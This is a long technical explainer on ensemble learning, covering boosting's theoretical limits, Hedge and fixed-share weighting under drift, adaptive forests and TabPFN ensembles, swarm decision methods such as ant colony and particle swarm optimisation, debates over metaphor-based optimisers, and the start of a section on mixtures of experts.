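AdaBoost's guarantee requires the weak learner to beat guessing in every round, on whatever weights the earlier rounds have produced. A learner that beats guessing on the original data may not do so after reweighting. Kearns described a problem in which about 1% of cases are easy to recognise and no efficient program can distinguish the rest from coin flips, under a standard assumption from cryptography. A learner can be right 50.5% of the time by answering the easy cases and guessing the others. Once boosting moves the weight to the other 99%, no efficient learner can do usefully better than guessing. Schapire's theorem still holds because its definition of a weak learner excludes this one, but there may be no learner that meets that definition on a real data set.

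Wrong labels cause a related problem. Suppose a clerk records an on-time order as late, and AdaBoost's total vote goes against that label by 3. The order then has about 400 times the weight of one whose label the vote supports by 3, since exp(6) ≈ 403. Later trees are trained largely to reproduce the clerk's mistake. With a logistic loss, whose weights level off, the ratio is about 20.

That is gentler, but it doesn't remove the weakness. In 2008 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio studied boosters that minimise a loss from a broad convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) family, which includes both of these losses. They proved that for any such booster and any nonzero rate of random label errors, there is a data set that the booster learns well from clean labels, but on which it does no better than guessing once the errors are added. They designed these data sets to cause failure, so ordinary label noise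 may do much less harm. Some boosters outside the family, such as BrownBoost, reduce the weight of examples that learners repeatedly get wrong, and can learn from Long and Servedio's data.

Theorists have also studied agnostic boosting, where there may be no rule that fits all the labels and the aim is to come close to the best rule in some reference class. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) reduced the number of examples this requires. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) reports that an earlier method needed nearly as few examples as possible but had to run the weak learner an exponential number of times. The paper's own method runs in polynomial time when the problem's other parameters are fixed.

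### Why more machines don't replace rounds

Boosting must train its learners one after another, because each round's weights depend on the learners before it. A random forest, by contrast, can train 500 trees on 500 machines at once. If each weak learner takes a day to train, 350 rounds of boosting take almost a year. Training in sequence is tolerable for small trees but a serious obstacle for neural networks.

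Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that no booster can greatly reduce the number of successive rounds without running the weak learner exponentially many times per round. Their proof uses a weak learner that reveals as little as possible. In each round it answers correctly outside a hidden random set of cases and guesses inside it. If the hidden set contains a share 1 − 2*g* of the cases, the learner is right with probability 2*g* + ½(1 − 2*g*) = ½ + *g*, as required. Running it repeatedly in the same round reveals nothing about the labels inside the hidden set unless the number of runs is exponentially large. Each later round uses a smaller hidden set, which contains the same share of the previous one. With *g* = 0.1, ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the labels hidden.

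This left open the possibility that boosting might need only about 1/*g* rounds instead of 1/*g*², ignoring logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (Lyu, Wu and Yang, 2024) ruled this out using a weak learner whose answers resemble tosses of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 40% of the time takes on the order of 1/*g*² tosses, and each round provides roughly one toss per case.

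The number of extra runs needed to reduce the rounds depends on how flexible the weak learner is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of cases that the learner's rules can label in every combination. For one-split trees that use only the order time, *d* = 2, because no single cut-off can label three successive orders late, on time and late. Da Cunha and colleagues found that dividing AdaBoost's number of rounds by *R* takes about exp(*dR*) runs of the weak learner per round, ignoring constants, and that no method can do much better over most of the range. With *d* = 10, halving the rounds would take exp(20), or nearly 500 million, runs per round.

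This method trains a large pool of learners at once on resamples, as in bagging, and then takes several boosting steps by choosing learners from the pool. Each step moves the weights on the training examples further from the weights used to draw the resamples, so a suitable learner becomes exponentially harder to find. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) avoids a related lower bound on the total number of runs, but only by restricting the kinds of rule it has to learn.

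### How much data a weak edge costs

Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, worked out the smallest number of examples that guarantees an error rate of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, it is

*d*/(*g*²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε

With *d* = 10, *g* = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 100,000. Halving the edge quadruples it. Larsen and Ritzert proved that for some problems, any algorithm needs this many examples, even one that doesn't use weak learners and knows in advance which rules are possible. Replacing the group with a single large model would not reduce the number of examples needed for those problems.

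AdaBoost doesn't quite reach this limit. Høgsgaard proved that its worst-case error is about ln(*ng*²/*d*) times the optimum, where *n* is the number of examples. For a million examples and the same *d* and *g*, this is about 7 times the optimum, again ignoring constants.

Larsen and Ritzert reached the optimum by drawing many overlapping subsamples of the data, running a version of AdaBoost on each, and taking a majority vote of the resulting ensembles. Their method uses about 240 subsamples for 1,000 examples and about 57,000 for a million. Later methods need far fewer. Larsen showed in 2023 that it is enough for the number of bagged resamples to grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, proved that a vote of just three AdaBoost ensembles, each trained on an independent sample, has the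 best possible average error up to a constant factor.

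## How does a group of learners keep up with a changing environment?

An ensemble usually fixes each member's weight during training. If the town then closes a bridge, the pizza shop's best forecaster may become its worst, and the shop has to revise the weights as deliveries come in. The theory of prediction with expert advice covers this situation. Theorists call the members experts but don't assume that they predict well. In each round, every member makes a prediction, the group combines the predictions into one, the true answer arrives, and each member receives a loss between 0 and 1.

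### Weighting by past performance

The standard method is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published together with AdaBoost. After every round, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The learning rate η controls how much a single round changes the weights.

Suppose three forecasters start with equal weights and predict that a delivery will take 28, 20 and 12 minutes. The combined forecast is 20 minutes, and the delivery takes 30. If the loss is the error divided by 20 minutes (and never more than 1), a learning rate of 1 gives these new weights:

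| Forecast | Loss | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.47 |
| 20 minutes | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.32 |
| 12 minutes | 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.21 |

If the three made the same forecasts for the next order, the group would predict about 22 minutes.

The usual measure of success is regret, the group's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. With *N* experts, *T* rounds and η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) sets out, Hedge guarantees that

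regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*)

For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound on regret is about 34 units of loss, or 0.034 per round. Over 4,000 rounds the total doubles, which halves the bound per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. Using a thousand experts over 1,000 rounds would raise it only from 34 to 59.

The proof follows the total weight, without rescaling. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, so the total starts at *N*. If the best expert's total loss is *L*\*, its final weight is exp(−η*L*\*), and the total can't be smaller than that. A round in which the group loses ℓ multiplies the total by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the group loses *L* altogether, the final total is therefore at most *N* exp(−η*L* + η²*T*/8). Comparing the two limits gives

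*L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

The first term is the extra loss from being slow to find the best expert, and the second is the extra loss from overreacting to single rounds. The recommended η makes them equal, at about 17 units each in the example.

The bound holds however the data are generated, even if an opponent who knows the weights picks the losses, as long as the losses stay between 0 and 1. It also requires that the loss of the average forecast never exceed the average of the experts' losses, which is true of absolute error. Where this isn't true, the group can pick one expert at random, using the weights as probabilities, and the bound then applies to the group's expected loss. No algorithm can improve on the √(*T* ln *N*) rate in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), though on easier data the regret from following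 the current leader may stop growing.

### When the best expert changes

Hedge reacts slowly to change because it counts old mistakes as heavily as recent ones. Suppose expert A is right and expert B is wrong for 20 rounds, and then they swap. If each mistake halves an expert's weight, B has about a millionth of A's weight by then. A must make 20 mistakes before their weights are equal, so the group follows the wrong expert for about 20 rounds. If A had been right for 1,000 rounds before the swap, recovery would take another 1,000.

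In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied a remedy called fixed share. After each Hedge update, every expert passes a small fraction of its weight to the others. If A and B exchange 1% of their weight each round, B's share never falls below about 2%. Once B starts to outperform A, its share rises to 5%, 10%, 19%, 32%, 49% and then 65%, so B overtakes A in the sixth round, and would take about that long however long A had been ahead.

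Exchanging weight makes the group less accurate in stable periods, because the worse expert keeps some influence. If the group's forecast is a weighted average and B is always wrong, B's 2% of the weight adds about 21 units of loss over 1,000 rounds, compared with 1.3 for plain Hedge. Exchanging 10% instead of 1% would cut the recovery to about two rounds, but B would hold 18% of the weight for as long as A remained the better expert. The right fraction depends on how often conditions change, which may be unknown in advance.

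Fixed share also has a more demanding guarantee than plain Hedge, because it compares the group with the best schedule of experts. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes such a schedule as splitting the data into segments and choosing an expert for each. Ten experts, 1,000 rounds and four changes allow about 2.7 million billion schedules. An engineer could in principle run Hedge with every schedule as an expert. The regret against the best schedule would be at most 133 units, because the bound depends on the number of schedules only through its logarithm. Fixed share gets nearly the same guarantee while storing just ten weights.

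Another remedy is to rely less on old losses. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) combines a slow set of weights, based on all past losses, with a fast set based only on the most recent losses.

### Replacing members

Reweighting can only promote experts that are already in the group. Some ensembles therefore also create and remove members. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, which Zico Kolter and Marcus Maloof developed in the 2000s, each new example can change the group's membership:

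1. The members vote, with weights.
2. Each member that was wrong has its weight halved.
3. The program rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and deletes any member whose weight is below 0.01.
4. If the vote itself was wrong, the program adds an untrained member with a weight of 1.
5. Every member trains on the example.

The program deletes a member once its weight has been halved seven more times than the best member's. To avoid constantly replacing members when the data is noisy, the program can run steps 2 to 4 only once every set number of examples.

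Other ensembles use a drift detector, a statistical test that compares an older stretch of data with a newer one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, declare a change when the error rate on *n*₂ new cases exceeds the rate on *n*₁ older ones by more than

√(½ (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ln(1/δ))

where a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With δ = 0.001 and 500 older cases, the rise must exceed 20 percentage points if there are 100 new cases, and 14 points if there are 300. Small changes therefore take longer to confirm. A test like this also needs the correct answers. Detectors that look only at the inputs don't need them, but can't notice when staff start reporting a newsletter that looks the same as ever.

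Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is a poorly defined task. When conditions change gradually, no split of the data gives a clean "before" and "after". Real datasets also rarely record when drift happened, so a detector's alarms usually can't be checked. If an ensemble improves after a detector is added, that doesn't show that the detector works, because frequent retraining on recent data often helps anyway.

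Adaptive Random Forest is probably the best-known ensemble with built-in detectors. It imitates bagging on a stream by training each tree on each new example a random number of times, six on average, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains. Each tree has its own detector. When the detector gives a warning, a replacement tree starts training in the background, and it replaces the old tree if the detector confirms the change. The trees' votes are weighted by accuracy, which can cause the same problem as in Hedge. On one artificial stream in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification* (2026), trees built on features that no longer mattered kept large weights from their earlier accuracy, which delayed the forest's recovery.

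With many trees, the first replacement comes sooner, because only one of the forest's detectors has to raise an alarm. If ten trees had independent, memoryless delays, the first replacement would come ten times sooner on average than with one tree. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) measured a speed-up of at least 4 times on artificial shifts that raised the error rate by 14 points, and at least 8 times on shifts that raised it by 33 points.

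But the swaps contributed little to the recovery. When Minato and colleagues replayed the same shifts with parts of the forest switched off, ordinary training of the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the recovery and the first swap for 0.7%. These were simple shifts of one boundary, so replacement may matter more when an old tree's questions have become useless.

Quick recovery can also hide a change from the people running the system. Minato and colleagues attached an outside monitor that adds up excess errors until they reach a threshold. At a strict setting, the monitor detected none of the shifts that raised the error rate by more than 24 points, because the forest recovered before enough errors accumulated. A company whose spam filter adapts this quickly might never learn that a new kind of attack has begun.

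### Tests against a single learner

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested Adaptive Random Forest on 11 streams of mostly real data, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. They compared it with a single Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, which trains continually and replaces its own branches when a detector finds they have become inaccurate. The forest was more accurate on ten streams and tied on the eleventh, where always giving the most common answer did equally well. On a stream of insect readings with abrupt changes, the forest was right 71.4% of the time and the tree 57.7%. The gap was smaller on the electricity data, where the forest was right 88.3% of the time and the tree 84.6%.

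That is a clear win for the group, but forests beat single trees on unchanging data too. To see how much the drift detectors contributed, Gower-Winter and colleagues also ran ordinary random forests that were rebuilt on a fixed schedule, with no detector at all. Averaging their results over the 11 streams gives:

| Learner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single adaptive tree, updated after every example | 68.0% |
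| Adaptive Random Forest, updated after every example | 79.9% |
| Adaptive Random Forest, updated on the fixed schedule | 74.5% |
| Ordinary forest, rebuilt from the latest batch | 76.8% |
| Ordinary forest, rebuilt from all past data | 78.4% |

On equal schedules, both ordinary forests were more accurate on average than the adaptive one. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adaptive forest, because the default settings gave it ten trees and the ordinary forests a hundred. Still, most of the advantage over the single tree seems to come from using a forest and retraining it often. Average accuracy also doesn't measure recovery time, on which Samadi and Schuppert based their claim for their oxygen forecasts.

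A strong single learner can outperform a group. On 29 real streams, Wu and colleagues measured average accuracies of 64.3% for the adaptive tree, 73.4% for Adaptive Random Forest and 83.3% for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN adapted without changing its parameters. Before each batch of predictions, it read the latest 1,000 labelled cases, so new cases replaced old ones.

Wu and colleagues then built a group from TabPFN itself. Their program stores up to 12 sets of past cases and uses each set to produce a separate prediction from the same network. It weights the predictions with Hedge's exponential rule, counting only the losses on the latest labelled batch. A slower set of weights limits how much the group can lose by relying on its stored cases. The group averaged 83.8%, half a point better than the single window, and was never more than 0.23 points worse on any stream.

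In timing tests on three of the streams, a version of the group took about five times as long per batch as the single window (1.07 seconds against 0.22). A longer single window of 3,000 cases took 0.42 seconds and beat the group on 21 of the 29 streams. The group was still 0.31 points ahead on average, because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes.

Stored cases should help most when old conditions return, as when a spam campaign resumes after a few months. On 24 artificial streams with repeating patterns, the single window was right 61.9% of the time and the group 86.4%. A simpler method closed most of that gap: a single TabPFN that emptied its window whenever a detector found drift reached 84.1%. The group's remaining advantage depended on how hard the old pattern was to relearn. TabPFN needed 50 cases to learn some patterns and more than 1,000 to learn others, and remembering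 helped much only with the slow ones.

### Reweighting large forecasting models

The same ideas apply to time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many kinds of sequence, such as sales or electricity use. *Synapse* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined six of these models on a benchmark of 23 data sets. It scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Lower scores are better, and the best single model scored 0.516, the six with equal weights 0.507, and the six with changing weights 0.496, about 4% better than the best single model. For the central forecast alone, the gain was about 1%, and at short horizons there was no gain on either measure.

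Synapse doesn't have Hedge's guarantee, because it changes its weights partway through a forecast, before any outcomes are known. It treats its own central prediction as the true answer and gives more weight to the models that agree with it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the consensus over a model that is right to disagree. Synapse gave its largest weight to the model that turned out best on 23.5% of time steps, compared with 16.7% expected from choosing at random.

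*AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined five weather forecasting systems over India during 2024 and 2025, updating their weights from observed temperatures. The online mixture had a CRPS of 0.515 (lower is better), against 0.583 for the best single system. An equal-weight average scored 0.699 because three of the five systems scored above 1, so the whole gain came from the weighting. The method's regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, even against the best fixed mixture of the five, which is a stronger guarantee than Hedge's.

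Online weighting can also protect against a bad modification. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) combined a fixed forecaster with two small programs that try to correct its errors, one trained beforehand and one that keeps learning. They tested 28 combinations of data set and forecaster, using four forecasters, two of which were foundation models. The weighted group's results ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the original forecaster to 11.5% more accurate. In a separate test on European electricity demand, a corrector used alone roughly doubled the squared error in the zone where the original forecast was best.

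### When no member suits the new conditions

A regret bound compares the group only with the experts it has. Suppose all the shop's forecasters learned from deliveries made before the bridge closed, and they now predict 18, 20 and 22 minutes for deliveries that take 35. Every weighted average of these predictions lies between 18 and 22, so the group's forecast is at least 13 minutes too low. The group could therefore have no regret and still forecast badly. Fixed share has the same limitation, because it only shifts weight more quickly among the same three forecasters.

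The shop needs a new member, such as a corrector that adds last week's average error to the middle forecast. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) takes a similar approach to predicting French electricity demand from 2019 to early 2021. It starts with a pool of models trained only on data up to 2018 and adds members that forget past data at different rates.

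New members don't help if they learn from the same faulty records. European grid operators publish provisional demand figures quickly and settled ones months later. Kim and colleagues trained their correctors on the provisional figures and scored the group on the settled ones. The group beat the original forecast in only four of seven zones, because its members shared a bias that no weighted average could remove. Training on the settled figures restored the improvement in all seven, even with a 30-day delay.

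## How do swarms without a leader reach a decision?

A swarm has no central program like the one in Hedge, which receives every member's losses and sets every weight. Its members respond only to their neighbours or to marks in a shared environment, yet an ant colony can settle on a short route to food and a bee colony can agree on a new home. Most swarm methods use positive feedback to make popular options more popular, some kind of forgetting to weaken options that lose support, and a stopping rule to end the search.

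### Trails that evaporate

Ants of many species lay scent on the way home from food, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. Marco Dorigo turned this into a search method, ant colony optimisation, in 1992. *Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, 2013) describes it as many simulated ants building solutions in parallel and then pooling what they found in a shared memory. The memory holds a number, called pheromone, for each piece of a solution, such as each stretch of road in a delivery route.

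Suppose ten simulated couriers have to choose between a 10-kilometre road and a 20-kilometre one, and both trails start with a strength of 1.

1. Each courier picks a road at random, with probabilities in proportion to the trail strengths.
2. Half of each trail evaporates.
3. Each courier adds 0.2 to the trail on the short road or 0.1 to the trail on the long one.
4. The program repeats these steps for a set number of rounds, or until the best route stops improving.

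If five couriers take each road in the first round, the short road's trail becomes 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.5 and the long road's becomes 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0. About 60% of the couriers then take the short road, rising to about 68%, 75% and 81% in later rounds, even though no courier compares the two roads.

Evaporation removes more than 99% of an unused trail's strength in seven rounds, so couriers don't keep following a road merely because it used to be good. But it also nearly erases the trail on the long road, so if roadworks later make that road the faster one, hardly any courier will be on it to find out. Many programs therefore set a minimum trail strength, much as fixed share keeps a little weight on experts that have fallen behind.

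Feedback that is too strong can make an early chance outcome permanent. Suppose all ten couriers happen to take the long road in the first round. Under the proportional rule, the short road's share drops to 25% and then climbs again. If couriers instead choose in proportion to the square of the trail strength, the short road's share drops to 10%, then 7%, then 4%, and the group settles on the long road.

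### Scouts and quorums

When a honeybee colony divides, the queen leaves with thousands of scouts, who have to find a new nest site.

1. A scout that finds a possible site returns and advertises it with a waggle dance. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, better sites get more intense dances.
2. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and, if they approve of it, dance for it too. This is the positive feedback.
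3. Scouts committed to rival sites deliver stop signals to the dancer, and a bee that receives several of them becomes uncommitted again.
4. Every scout stops dancing after a while, however good its site, so support for poor sites fades, as *The neglected bee trees* explains.
5. The colony decides once the scouts committed to one site reach a quorum.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* models this with an equation for xᵢ, the share of scouts committed to site *i*. With x_u for the uncommitted share,

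rate of change of xᵢ = γᵢx_u + ρᵢx_u xᵢ − αᵢxᵢ − (sum over rival sites *j* of βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ)

The four terms stand for discovery, recruitment, abandonment and stop signals. Suppose 20% of scouts support a good site, 10% support a mediocre one and 70% are uncommitted. Let the hourly rates be γ = 0.05, α = 0.2 and β = 1 for both sites, with ρ = 0.8 for the good site and 0.4 for the mediocre one. Support for the good site then grows by 0.035 + 0.112 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.087 an hour, or about 9 percentage points, and support for the mediocre one grows by about 2 points.

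Each site loses 2% of all scouts per hour to stop signals, but that is a tenth of the good site's supporters and a fifth of the mediocre site's. Stop signals therefore widen any lead, which helps most when two sites are equally good and dancing alone could leave the colony split. The colony can choose between sites even though most of the bees that visit sites see only one.

Rock ants also use a quorum. A scout first leads nestmates to a promising nest one at a time, which is slow. According to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, an ant seems to need about two minutes in the new nest to judge whether enough others are there. If there are, the ants switch to carrying nestmates, which is much faster.

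A larger quorum should make the choice slower but more accurate, for the same reason that majority votes become more accurate with more voters in Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose scouts report one at a time and each independently supports the better of two sites with probability 0.6. With a quorum of three, the swarm picks the better site 68% of the time, after three to five reports. With a quorum of eleven, it picks the better site 83% of the time but needs 11 to 21 reports. Rock ants change their quorum when conditions make a move more urgent.

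Experiments don't always find this trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, ant colonies repeatedly chose between new nests that differed in varying numbers of attributes, such as brightness. Each colony spent 4 to 7 days in its home nest between trials. Colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, but took no longer to choose. Moves took about 68 minutes on average, and colonies got faster with practice. This is fairly weak evidence against a trade-off, because extra differences make the choice easier. A more direct test would keep the nests the same and vary how urgently the ants needed to move.

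A colony may also be able to improve both speed and accuracy. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* simulated 100 ants and found that sending out more scouts made the choice faster and more accurate at some settings, but at others faster choices were less accurate. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* suggests that ants could also improve both by gathering information before they need to move.

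### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995, searches for the best value of one or more numbers. Each particle is a candidate solution with a position *x* and a velocity *v*. The program stores the best position that each particle has found, *p*, and the best that any of them has found, *g*. In the usual modern form, each step updates every particle like this:

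v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

The inertia ω sets how much of its old velocity a particle keeps. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the two best positions attract it, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose the pizza shop wants the best oven temperature and uses ω = 0.7 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.5. One particle is at 240°C with a velocity of +10. Its own best is 250°C and the group's is 280°C. If r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, then

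v = 0.7 × 10 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 7 + 6 + 36 = 49

The particle moves to 289°C, past the group's best of 280°C, and the shop tests a pizza at that temperature. If this pizza is better than the one at 280°C, then 289°C becomes the new *g* and attracts every other particle. This is the positive feedback, since each improvement brings more tests to the same area. The program stops after a set number of steps, or when *g* hasn't improved for a while.

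The coefficients trade exploration against convergence. High inertia sends particles on long sweeps. A high c₁ keeps each particle near its own discoveries, so the group stays spread out, while a high c₂ gathers the group quickly, perhaps around the first decent temperature it finds. If the best positions stay fixed and c₁ = c₂, the particles' scatter stays bounded only when

c₁ + c₂ < 24(1 − ω²)/(7 − 5ω)

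For ω = 0.7, the limit is about 3.5, so the shop's total of 3 is safe. For ω = 0.9, the limit drops to about 1.8, and the same total would make the swings grow without bound.

With ω = 0.7, less than 3% of a push remains after ten steps, but the stored positions *p* and *g* never fade, which is a problem if the optimum moves. Suppose the whole swarm has converged on 280°C and the shop then changes its flour, so that 250°C becomes best. Every particle has *x*, *p* and *g* at about 280°C and a velocity near zero, so every term in the update is close to zero and the swarm stays where it is. The score stored for *g* also comes from the old flour, and may be higher than anything the new flour can achieve. Retesting the stored positions corrects the scores, but the particles remain bunched together, so engineers often scatter some of them as well.

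The standard version isn't fully leaderless, because a program has to store *g*, the best position the swarm has found, and share it with every member. Other versions replace *g* with the best position among a few neighbours, which slows convergence and keeps the swarm spread out for longer.

### Moving and matching trained models

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, used a particle swarm in which each particle's position is a set of language-model parameters. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B separately on ten kinds of data, then blended random pairs of the resulting models to make 20 particles.

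The update adds a push away from the worst position found so far. It also shrinks the step length by 5% each round, and returns a particle to its own best position if that position hasn't improved for five rounds. The search ends after 50 rounds, or after ten without a new group best. All the particles share one objective, and the search returns only the best model.

Accuracy on as few as 200 questions guided the search. On new school-level maths problems, the final model was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the best starting model and 35.4% for the best other combining method. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, it beat the best other method by only 1.5 percentage points. The methods didn't use equal amounts of computation. A full run requires up to 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 answers, and Feng and colleagues also searched over the coefficients, whereas averaging the ten models'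 parameters needs no search.

Swarms that started from ten different models scored 35.3% higher on average than swarms that started from ten copies of one model. In more than half of the searches, the model that finished best had started in the bottom half of the group.

Unlike a vote, this kind of search can produce answers that no starting member gave. Among questions that every starting model got wrong, at least one model was right after the search on 36.0% to 53.5% of them, depending on the data set. That is a lenient standard, since one of many models can easily guess right on a multiple-choice question. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a search can get stuck near a merely decent solution, and suggest occasionally reversing the pulls to help particles escape.

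*SwarmSys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method based on ant trails. Its agents all run on GPT-4o. Explorers split a problem into subtasks, workers solve them and validators check the results. The program describes each agent and each subtask with a list of numbers, and tends to pair agents with subtasks whose lists are similar to theirs. When a validator approves a contribution, the program makes similar pairings more likely in future. There is no explicit equivalent of a trail evaporating, but pairings that earn no approval become less likely relative to the others. Each agent also tries a more random pairing about 15% of the time at first, and up to 35% if it has been doing badly.

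Li and colleagues varied the number of agents on a maths exam and compared SwarmSys with versions that paired agents and subtasks at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Version | 4 agents | 8 | 14 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmSys | 74.3 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Roles, random pairing | 56.3 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| No roles, random pairing | 43.2 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 43.8 |

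With four agents, learned pairing raised the score by 18 points, while going from 4 agents to 14 added only 3. The drop from 77.3% to 76.5% could easily be chance, because even a score based on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A single GPT-4o that revised its own answers scored 79.3% on the same exam, higher than every swarm in the table. But it did much worse on the other two exams and averaged 55.5% over all three, compared with 65.8% for eight SwarmSys agents.

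### A swarm that doesn't learn

None of these rules requires the members themselves to learn. Wilkerson (2026), in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore—exploit equilibrium allocation*, simulated 200 foragers that never measure how much food they get. In each step:

1. A forager with no food nearby wanders, mostly in short hops with occasional long ones.
2. A forager that finds food becomes active.
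3. An inactive forager becomes active if at least 18% of its neighbours are, and then moves in their direction. This repeats until no more foragers join.
4. Foragers at the same source share its food equally.

A forager with 10 neighbours needs 2 active ones to join, and one with 20 needs 4. As a place gets crowded, foragers gain neighbours faster than they gain active neighbours, so recruitment stops and some go back to wandering, which is how the swarm forgets. The swarm has no stopping rule and just holds its arrangement.

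The target is the ideal free distribution, in which the number of foragers in each patch is proportional to its food. If one patch yields 30 units an hour and another 10, 40 foragers should split 30 to 10, so that each gets one unit an hour and none gains by moving. Wilkerson measured how steeply the number of foragers rose with a patch's richness on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The slope was 1.14, so the match was only approximate and some foragers could still have gained by moving. The slope fell to 0.006 when recruited foragers moved in random directions instead of towards the find. When Wilkerson relocated the food partway through, the swarm returned to about its previous quality, which a converged particle swarm might not do.

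Wilkerson also trained several kinds of reinforcement learner (programs that learn from reward) for 150,000 steps in the same environment. The untrained swarm and the best learner both collected 80% of the physical maximum when food was clustered, but when it was scarce, the swarm collected 22% and the best learner 33%.

In a simpler test, learners chose patches directly, and the reward was changed so that crowding no longer reduced anyone's share. The best plan was then for everyone to go to the richest patch. The learners adapted and reached 80–97% of the optimum, but the swarm kept spreading out and reached 45%. The swarm's rule needs no training because Wilkerson designed it for problems with crowding, but it cannot detect when a problem is of another kind. The no-free-lunch theorems make the more general point that search methods suit some problems and not others.

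### New names for old methods

The success of optimisers based on ants and flocks led researchers to publish hundreds of other "nature-inspired" ones, based on bats, fireflies, water drops and jazz musicians. Sörensen argued that most of them are old methods with new vocabulary, and that "renaming existing concepts does not count as a contribution". His main example is harmony search, where a "harmony" is a solution and a "note" is the value of one variable. Dennis Weyland had argued in 2010 that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, which date from 1973. Sörensen accepted some metaphors, and credited ant colony optimisation with adding new ideas.

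The problem has continued. *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) counts more than 500 metaphor-based algorithms. One is the grey wolf optimiser, whose "wolves" move towards an average of the best solutions, much as particles do in a particle swarm.

Zong Woo Geem, who introduced harmony search, defended it in *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* (2010), arguing that it differs from evolution strategies and that an algorithm survives through performance rather than novelty. In *Metaheuristics in structural optimization and discussions on harmony search algorithm* (2016), Saka, Hasancebi and Geem added that the metaphor behind an algorithm is unimportant if engineers get efficient, robust tools.

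That defence depends on fair tests, and Sörensen complained that many researchers tune their methods to a few easy problems. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) tested 294 implementations, including some established methods, on 24 standard functions with 2 to 20 variables. Some did consistently worse than random search, in a few cases probably because the code was faulty. Others beat several established methods. Cuckoo search, which earlier work had shown to be a reformulated evolution strategy, was among the strong performers. Geem and Sörensen can therefore both be right about the same algorithm, since it can work well without being new.

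## How is it decided which learner acts and which gets the credit?

A vote uses every member on every case, but a group of specialists has to choose one or a few of them each time. It also has to solve the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out whose contribution caused a result. If the pizza shop gets a five-star review, the cook, the packer and the driver all had a part in it, but the single rating doesn't show how much each of them contributed.

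Choosing who acts and assigning credit affect each other. The group chooses members using the credit they have earned so far, and members learn only from the cases they receive, so the choice determines who improves. A driver who gets one lucky tip may be sent on all the long trips, and then no other driver learns those streets. Even a perfect choice fails when every member is wrong, as a vote does.

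### Gates and experts

A mixture of experts uses a small network, called the gate or router, to choose. The gate computes a score *x*ᵢ for each expert from the input, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / [exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N)]

The design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). Earlier versions blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. Each expert then learned to cancel whatever error the others left, so many experts took part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues wanted specialists, so they made each expert produce the entire answer and used this loss, where *e*ᵢ is the error of expert *i*:

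L = −ln[p₁ exp(−½e₁²) + … + p_N exp(−½e_N²)]

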